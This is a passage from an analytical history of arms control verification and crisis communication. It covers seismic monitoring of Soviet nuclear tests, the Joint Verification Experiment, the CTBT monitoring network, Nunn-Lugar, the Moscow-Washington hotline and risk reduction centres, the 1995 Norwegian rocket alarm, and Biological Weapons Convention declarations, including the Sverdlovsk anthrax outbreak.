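Even with the right correction, measurements vary. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it. The congressional study found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above the limit, depending on the method, and so did about the same number of American tests. These results were all consistent with both countries obeying the treaty. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no incentive to favor the Soviets, was one of the first groups to reach this conclusion about the Soviet Union.

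Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test has less than a one-in-forty chance of being measured at 150 or below, and a country that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly be caught. Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining measurements of different types of seismic wave. Combining Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of K, gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5.

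Sharing the yields of a few past tests would have removed most of the systematic error. Under the 1974 treaty's protocol, each country would tell the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. The exchange was to take place on ratification, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. As a result, the two sides did not exchange the data until 1988.

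### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be carrying out small tests in secret. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, spoke with the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. Velikhov proposed that outsiders come to the Soviet Union to check whether testing had stopped.

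Governments could not easily take up the offer. In *Citizen Scientist* (2019), an interview with Tomoko Kurokawa, von Hippel recalls that an international group of members of parliament could not monitor the Soviet moratorium unless the United States joined it, and that the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, had no such constraints. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 and quickly raised a million dollars from foundations. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American university researchers set up the first of three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site on 9 July.

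Velikhov had urged them to hurry. According to von Hippel, who heard the story from Velikhov, the Politburo's hardliners strongly opposed the project and Gorbachev then suggested dropping it. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." In an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy (1997), however, Velikhov said he had obtained permission beforehand from Gorbachev and from Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet general staff. Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev agreed in private and then wavered when his colleagues objected.

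The Soviet Union took little military risk by allowing the seismometers. A seismometer nearly 200 kilometres from a test site records how large an explosion is without revealing what an inspector at the site might learn about the weapon. Measuring from that distance largely avoids the trade-off between monitoring and security that often prevents arms control. The scientists also set off chemical explosions of known size to learn how seismic waves travelled in the area, and their instruments clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tons from 255 kilometres away.

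In Washington the stations mattered more as a political demonstration. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the stations' first seismogram in the House. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. The administration did not change its policy, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. That year members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

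Velikhov then opened other secret sites to American visitors, as von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recount in *An appreciation*. In 1987 members of Congress and journalists visited a radar station under construction in Siberia, and confirmed American suspicions that its location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government later began to demolish it. In 1989 the Soviet Union let Americans measure the radiation from a real warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea, although the bomb designer Yuli Khariton objected. Another group visited a laser that the Defense Department had described as an anti-satellite weapon, and eased American fears by finding that it wasn't one.

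In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), von Hippel credits the 1986 stations with reviving the negotiations that produced a complete test ban ten years later. The stations did show that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments, and doubt about this had been a central obstacle since 1958. But von Hippel helped to organise the project, and much else changed before Congress voted in 1992 to phase out American tests. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and protests in Kazakhstan over leaks of radioactive material had helped to close the main Soviet test site.

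### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan preferred an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, and scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

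The administration called this method more accurate than seismology, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But its accuracy depends on knowing the rock and the layout of the test precisely. At 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The method also can't measure secret tests, because it requires drilling near the explosion site in advance. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to avoid a complete ban saw this limitation as an advantage.

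The two governments agreed to compare methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Nevada result was awkward for the United States. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Tass, the Soviet news agency, reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. American officials replied that the test was clearly legal, and they were probably right, since the CORRTEX figures exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error. But the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that the United States had been calling likely violations.

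In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves alone to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion, very close to the on-site measurements. One explosion cannot establish how accurate a method is in general, but the result supported the correction that seismologists had been recommending for years, and therefore the view that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

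In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union completed new protocols to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The protocols allowed each side to use CORRTEX at the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and to take readings at seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaties came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last test seven weeks earlier, so the United States never used its new rights on a Soviet explosion.

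The governments were less open with everyone else than with each other. In 1988 the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests, and Soviet officials later said they were willing to publish them. Van der Vink and Paine report that the American government still refused to release the figures, even when campaigners sued. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the organisation that had set up the 1986 stations, but independent seismologists could have used the figures to check the American government's accusations.

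### The International Monitoring System

Most countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, after it opened for signature in 1996. It is not yet in force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But an organisation in Vienna has been building the treaty's monitoring network anyway, and about nine-tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are working.

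| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gas |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

Each country usually runs the stations on its own territory and sends the readings to Vienna. Analysts there combine them into lists of events, and every country that has signed the treaty can receive both the lists and the raw data. Countries without their own spy satellites or seismic networks can use these to check what the great powers tell them. Governments have to decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, as the organisation does not formally accuse anyone of testing.

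The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first had a magnitude of only 4.1, and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 seismic stations detected it. The last had a magnitude of 6.1. The Semipalatinsk formula would give yields of about a third of a kiloton for the first test and 160 kilotons for the last. But nobody outside North Korea has calibrated its test site, so published estimates for the last test range from roughly 100 to 250 kilotons.

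Radioactive xenon gas, if it leaks out, can show that an explosion was nuclear rather than chemical, which seismic waves cannot. A station in northern Canada detected some two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the February 2013 test. After the other tests, the network found no gas that analysts could firmly link to North Korea. Nobody doubted that these explosions were nuclear, though, since North Korea wanted the world to know.

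### Silent stations and disputed tests

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile testing range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists, and radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russian officials said the accident involved an "isotope power source". American officials later said a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. The monitoring network's seismic and infrasound stations registered the blast.

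Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and on 13 August those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped too. The organisation's head said the station operators had reported communication problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister said the accident had nothing to do with the test ban and that sending data was voluntary. He had a point about the data, because the treaty was not in force. The stations later came back, but the timing suggests that someone wanted to keep the readings from other countries, which might have used them to work out what kind of reactor had exploded. A country that hosts monitoring stations can switch them off when others most want the data, although doing so attracts suspicion.

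States still disagree about whether small nuclear explosions have taken place. In late 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons and that the United States would test "on an equal basis". Both countries denied the accusation. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China denied this too.

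Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna organisation, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for anyone to determine their cause from those data alone. American officials gave the magnitude as 2.75.

An ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of roughly five tons by the Semipalatinsk formula. If decoupling made the signal 10 times smaller, the yield would be more than 100 tons, and if 70 times smaller, about 1,500 tons. So the recording is compatible with the American accusation, but also with a mining blast or a small earthquake. If the treaty were in force, other countries could ask for an inspection of the site. It isn't, so China would have to invite them, as Gorbachev did in 1986.

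### Locks for a rival's weapons

American officials shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union long before the two countries' scientists began measuring each other's nuclear tests. These locks interrupt a nuclear weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, where allied soldiers or a rogue officer might otherwise have been able to use the weapons.

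A stolen or misused Soviet weapon could start a nuclear war as easily as an American one, so the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. It passed on basic designs, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the locks publicly in a speech in Michigan. He could explain what a lock did and why it was useful without revealing the codes, the wiring of a particular bomb or the features that stopped a thief from bypassing the lock. The Soviet Union later put blocking devices on its missiles, but it is hard to tell whether the American information influenced that decision.

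This separation became harder as engineers built the locks deeper into the weapons, because explaining an advanced lock could reveal something about the bomb around it. The recipient may also not want a lock made by another country. When the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain hidden switches for disabling the bombs. It is safer for a recipient to accept only the idea and build its own version, because it then knows what is inside the device.

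### The laboratories and Nunn-Lugar

In the 1988 experiment, scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories worked together for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists was the experiment's most important result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. These contacts helped when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving some 30,000 nuclear weapons, thousands of them outside Russia. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited the Russian laboratories that had designed the Soviet bombs. The Russian scientists were no longer being paid regularly, and the Americans feared that some might sell their knowledge or the uranium and plutonium in their care.

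Congress had already passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million in the first year on helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme continued in Russia for two decades. It paid for cutting up missiles and submarines, fences and alarms at nuclear sites, and safer railway wagons and armoured containers for moving warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996.

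Much of this equipment protected warheads without American engineers having to see them. Russian staff could load a warhead into an American container themselves. In 1994 the two governments also agreed to exchange unclassified information on protecting warheads from fire, transport accidents and theft. This let the laboratories discuss how explosives behave in a fire without discussing bomb design.

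The approach was less successful when the United States wanted proof of how Russia was using its help. For years the United States supplied the Russian military with fencing for warhead storage sites that American officials could not visit. It also paid for a large facility to store weapons plutonium at Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, but the two sides never agreed on how to confirm that the plutonium came from weapons. Detailed radiation measurements could have revealed secrets of weapon design.

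Between 1996 and 2002, experts from Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a radiation detector with an "information barrier". The detector keeps its measurements inside a sealed system and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether the object meets agreed criteria, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium. This requires inspectors to trust that the host has not tampered with the machine, and the host to trust that it does not store the measurements. Both countries tested prototypes, but neither put its weapons material under such inspection.

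The Nunn-Lugar programme probably made theft less likely, though nobody can measure how much. No complete warhead is known to have been stolen, but smugglers did obtain smaller amounts of dangerous material. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that had apparently come from Russia. The programme is also credited with destroying Russian missiles. Arms control treaties already required Russia to scrap them, but Nunn-Lugar made the work faster and safer.

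Cooperation shrank as Russia recovered. By 2012 the Russian government could pay for its own nuclear security, resented receiving aid and disliked giving foreigners access to its nuclear sites. It declined to renew the main agreement, which expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy suspended most contacts between the laboratories, and at the end of that year Russia told American officials that it would end most of the remaining joint work on securing nuclear material. Each country still had an interest in the safety of the other's weapons, but the work depended on visits that needed permission from security services, which had come to see the visitors mainly as spies.

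## Crisis lines and accident notices between nuclear powers

The crisis lines between Washington and Moscow have outlasted most other nuclear cooperation between the two countries, partly because they only require one side to send a message and the other to read it, whereas inspections and laboratory visits require a host who will accept visitors.

### The Moscow-Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed on a faster channel. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provided for a telegraph circuit and a backup radio circuit, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader.

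The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried only text, though films often show it as a red telephone. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side translated what it received, which gave both leaders time to think. Each country made the key tapes that encrypted its own messages and gave copies to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines, which could send maps.

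The United States wanted to keep its hotline with the Soviet Union for emergencies, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. But operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to make sure it worked. The leaders first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean and used the line to tell the Soviet premier that they were only going to investigate.

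### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide what to send messages about. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), a treaty text with commentary, explains that the two governments worried that a technical fault, a human error or a misread incident could start a nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems. Each also promised to announce in advance any missile launch beyond its territory in the other's direction.

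The first two duties apply only when there is a risk of nuclear war, so they probably would not cover a bomber that crashes in its own country and scatters plutonium over a few farms. The duty to report unidentified objects is also very hard to carry out, because a government that thinks it may be under attack would have to tell the suspected attacker what its radars can detect.

Both sides kept quiet about false alarms. In November 1979 American computers mistakenly showed a large Soviet attack because of a training exercise, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after the news leaked. In September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and Moscow did not tell Washington about it.

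Moscow was more open in October 1986, when an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads, in the Atlantic near Bermuda. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that a message from Mikhail Gorbachev reached President Reagan two hours before the official Soviet announcement and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. If that assurance was correct, Gorbachev reported an accident that fell below the 1971 threshold.

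The Politburo record published by the National Security Archive (2016) shows why reporting the submarine accident was easier than reporting Chernobyl had been five months earlier. Some members feared that the Americans would salvage the sunken submarine and learn its design, but the head of the navy told them the design was out of date. Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Iceland and had seen how much damage the secrecy over Chernobyl had done. He also had little chance of hiding a burning submarine so close to the American coast.

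### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and aimed guns at each other, and sometimes collided. An agreement signed in May 1972 required captains to keep a safe distance, and banned mock attacks and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge. The navies also adopted special signals so that a captain could tell a nearby ship what he was about to do.

Naval officers ran the arrangement with little help from diplomats. If a captain broke the rules, the other navy protested to the naval attaché at the embassy, and once a year delegations met in private to review the complaints. Pedrozo (2012), in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not account for the whole decline.

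The record from periods of worse relations is more informative. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that American admirals considered postponing the annual meeting in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation flew to Moscow, though it declined the more lavish hospitality. In 1983, one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at these meetings. The US Navy had in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

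The agreement applied only on the high seas. In early 1988, Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the two countries disputed the right of passage, according to a book review published by Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the early 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that Washington and Moscow set up centres to watch for nuclear incidents and discuss each other's nuclear doctrines. The centres that the two governments agreed on in September 1987 had the narrower job of passing on the notices that arms control agreements required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet negotiators had insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters. Gottemoeller had been the State Department's senior arms control official.

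The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Staff in Washington work around the clock to translate each message and forward it to the agencies that need it. TIME magazine reported in 2023 that the line ran through satellites and undersea cables, that the American centre had two backup sites, and that messages arrived from Moscow every two hours even when there was nothing to report. Treaty notices follow formats agreed in advance, so an officer can send one without asking a minister.

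The centres exchanged 1,800 treaty messages in their first nine months, almost all about the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). But the number of messages is a poor measure of safety. According to figures the American centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov, it sent seven notices and received seven each year under the 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, although neither country had announced a test since 1992.

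The centre sent its best-known message, which was unrelated to any treaty, on 11 September 2001, after the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the centre send a short message saying the alert was "not directed at Russia". This was a good use of the line but perhaps not a decisive one, since Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled telling President Putin about the alert by telephone the same day and finding that he already knew.

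### The Norwegian rocket

On 21 December 1994, Norway's Foreign Ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a letter about three scientific rockets that would launch on unspecified mornings between 15 January and 10 February, depending on conditions. The ministry identified one as a four-stage Black Brant XII, listed where each stage would fall, and said that no reply was necessary.

Norway launched a Black Brant rocket on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It was larger than any of the 607 scientific rockets Norway had launched since 1962, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. The radar crew had not heard about the launch.

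David Hoffman of the Washington Post reconstructed what happened next in a 1998 article, which Senator Pat Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*). The operators knew their superiors might reprimand them for a false alarm, but a real missile could hit Russia's northern submarine bases within five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert on rather than risk being blamed for a disaster, and it reached the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. After several minutes it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea.

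Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and thinks it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, since the war in Chechnya was making his army look weak. Podvig also points out that Russian commanders would not have launched anything in response to a single missile.

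The Russian radar crew had still not been told about the launch five weeks after Norway sent its letter, and accounts differ on why. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence, and they assume that sending it through the Russian risk reduction centre would have prevented the alarm. But *Ministry Warned, Twice*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Yury Fokin, a Foreign Ministry official, insisted his ministry had told the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December. The Defence Ministry would not comment. If Fokin was right, the message was lost inside the ministry that housed the centre, and a better line from Oslo might not have helped. Someone may also have filed the letter as another routine launch without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than earlier ones.

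The alarm went up through the Russian command in minutes because each officer feared being blamed for holding it back. No one had a similar reason to make sure that Norway's routine letter about the northern lights reached a radar station. A government that sends a warning can do little about these incentives, but it can ask for confirmation that the radar operators have received it, whereas Norway's letter told recipients not to bother replying.

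### The warning centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share data from their early-warning systems, so that each side could check an alarm with the other while a missile was still in flight. American and Russian officers tried this together in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments worried that the date change would cause computer errors. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Each side would report the time, place and direction of each launch it detected, along with the class of missile and the expected area of impact. It would not share the raw data, which could have shown how well its satellites and radars worked.

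The centre never opened. Officials argued over taxes on American equipment and liability for damage, and by then the two countries were also quarrelling about missile defence. The governments could presumably have settled the tax dispute if they had considered the centre urgent. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the plan, but nothing came of it.

It would probably have helped most with research rockets and with missiles launched by other countries. If the United States appeared to be attacking, a Russian general would have had little reason to believe an American officer who said the screen showed nothing.

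### New START

The largest exchange of information between the two nuclear forces took place under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number. The two sides exchanged full lists twice a year and sent notices in between when a weapon moved to another base, entered or left service, or was about to leave the factory. Gottemoeller and Zhukov put the total at more than 25,000 notices. Their figures for the last full years are:

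| Year | Notices from Russia | Notices from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

For most of the treaty's life, inspectors could visit bases and compare what they found with the lists. The pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020 and they never resumed, so each side had to check the last three years of regular notices with its own satellites and other intelligence.

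Russia sent more notices under the New START treaty in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, than in 2021. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the notices helped prevent either side from misreading the other's movements, though they give no specific example. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending notices under it. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping Russia would return. American officials told TIME that Russia's notices of all kinds would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level.

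New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits informally. The offer was for only one year and did not include verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

Launch notices have continued because a separate 1988 agreement requires them. Each side must announce tests of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead and give the launch and impact areas. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Russian officials still say they are committed to these notices and to the crisis lines. The United States has proposed extending both to Britain, France and China, but by May 2026 the five countries had not agreed.

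### Unanswered calls to Beijing

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. American officials spent hours telephoning Chinese counterparts who did not take their calls, and China held the crew for 11 days. The two countries set up a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

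The United States and China also have a maritime agreement, signed in 1998 and modeled partly on the American-Soviet agreement of 1972. It provides for confidential annual meetings, but the U.S. Naval Institute points out that it omits the earlier agreement's system of signals between ships. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. In 1980, American admirals had been similarly tempted to call off their meeting with the Soviet navy.

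Chinese officials have objected that crisis lines make risky behaviour seem safer, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. In their view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and the United States could remove it by withdrawing them. A Chinese paper of August 2023, quoted by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, puts "crisis prevention over crisis control" and accuses unnamed countries of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks.

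This is the same risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in their model of shared safety methods, so the argument is plausible in theory. It also gives China a reason to leave calls unanswered, since American commanders may keep further away if they doubt that they could contain a collision. But the American-Soviet experience is evidence against the argument, because incidents at sea fell after 1972, when they should have risen if captains had relied on the new arrangements to rescue them. The comparison is imperfect because the American and Soviet navies harassed each other, whereas China runs no patrols off California on the scale of the American ones near China.

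China's record of giving notice before missile tests is mixed. It gave the United States some notice of a long-range test over the Pacific in September 2024, but reportedly gave little before a submarine-launched test on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The following month the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice. Russia called the appeal legally unfounded and said it was not aimed at Russia, because Russia already exchanged such notices with the United States, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

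### Habit and equipment

These failures occurred because the receiving government lacked a person who expected the message, had permission to deal with it and knew whom to tell, not because equipment broke. Norway's letter arrived in good time, and the telephones in Beijing worked. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that routine exchanges provide such a person, and that the Chinese government is unused to communication that senior officials do not supervise. The same difficulty could affect the US-China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026.

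The best evidence for their argument is a comparison between 2022 and 2023. Russia was fighting a war against a country armed by the United States and was making nuclear threats, yet its staff kept exchanging messages with Washington every two hours. China was not at war, but it cut off most military talks. If the general state of relations decided whether a line stayed open, Russia should have cut contact and China should have kept talking.

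Still, a test message between technicians does not show that a president would answer in a crisis, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a crisis. Twelve years of routine exchange also did not stop Putin from ending the New START notices. China has some practice too, as it has had an agreement with Russia on missile launch notices since 2009. Its officers can evidently handle routine messages to another nuclear power once their leaders allow them.

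## Biological research: declarations, hidden programmes and the dispute over publication

Radar can detect a missile launch and seismometers can detect most nuclear tests, but a factory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that grows bacteria for vaccines. The equipment is often the same, and staff can destroy the evidence in hours. To check a ban on biological weapons properly, governments would have to let foreigners into their defence laboratories and drug companies. The ban they agreed on in 1972 did not include inspections.

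### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 and has 189 members, which promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. They may still keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its owners intend.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia took accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to the Council in 2022, and the Council voted down its proposal for an investigation. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, which has four staff positions, notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*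 (2025) that, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no international organisation to carry it out.

In 1986 members agreed to send each other yearly declarations, hoping to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They widened the declarations in 1991, adding past weapons programmes and vaccine factories among other things, and revised them in 2011. The forms now cover the following (members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011):

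| Form | What a government reports |
|---|---|
| A | Its highest-security laboratories, and its research on defence against biological weapons |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish their results |
| E | Its laws and regulations |
| F | Its past offensive and defensive programmes, back to 1946 |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people |

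For the first three decades, fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in any given year. Participation has since risen, to 106 members in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), a report by Richard Guthrie, who follows the treaty's meetings. About two-fifths of the members still filed nothing in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 declarations and expected another record.

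The public can read a declaration only if the government that filed it agrees, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *CBM statistics* (2024). During the 2010s roughly a third were public. Other member states can read the rest, but few have the staff to study a hundred technical reports in several languages. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list a lack of analysis and doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate among the system's main weaknesses.

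Nobody checks the declarations, so their accuracy is unknown. Guthrie reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail to show whether a country is obeying the treaty, but asking for more might reduce the number of countries that reply. As a useful side effect, officials who fill in the forms have to find out what their own country's laboratories are doing, often by contacting ministries they rarely deal with.

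### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

When members agreed on the declarations in 1986, they had been arguing for six years about an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died there in April and May 1979. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, which was believable because anthrax was common among farm animals in the region. American officials suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of the city, and asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980.

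Experts could not settle the question from abroad. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented the meat story in detail. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible, but he later led the team that disproved it.

The first strong evidence came from two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but the pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues published their findings on 42 victims. The damage was worst in the lymph nodes of the chest, which is typical of inhaled anthrax. Eating infected meat usually harms the throat or gut instead.

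Meselson's team went to the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and families, visited graves, and used an official list of the dead to trace addresses. The researchers then mapped where each victim had lived and worked in early April 1979.

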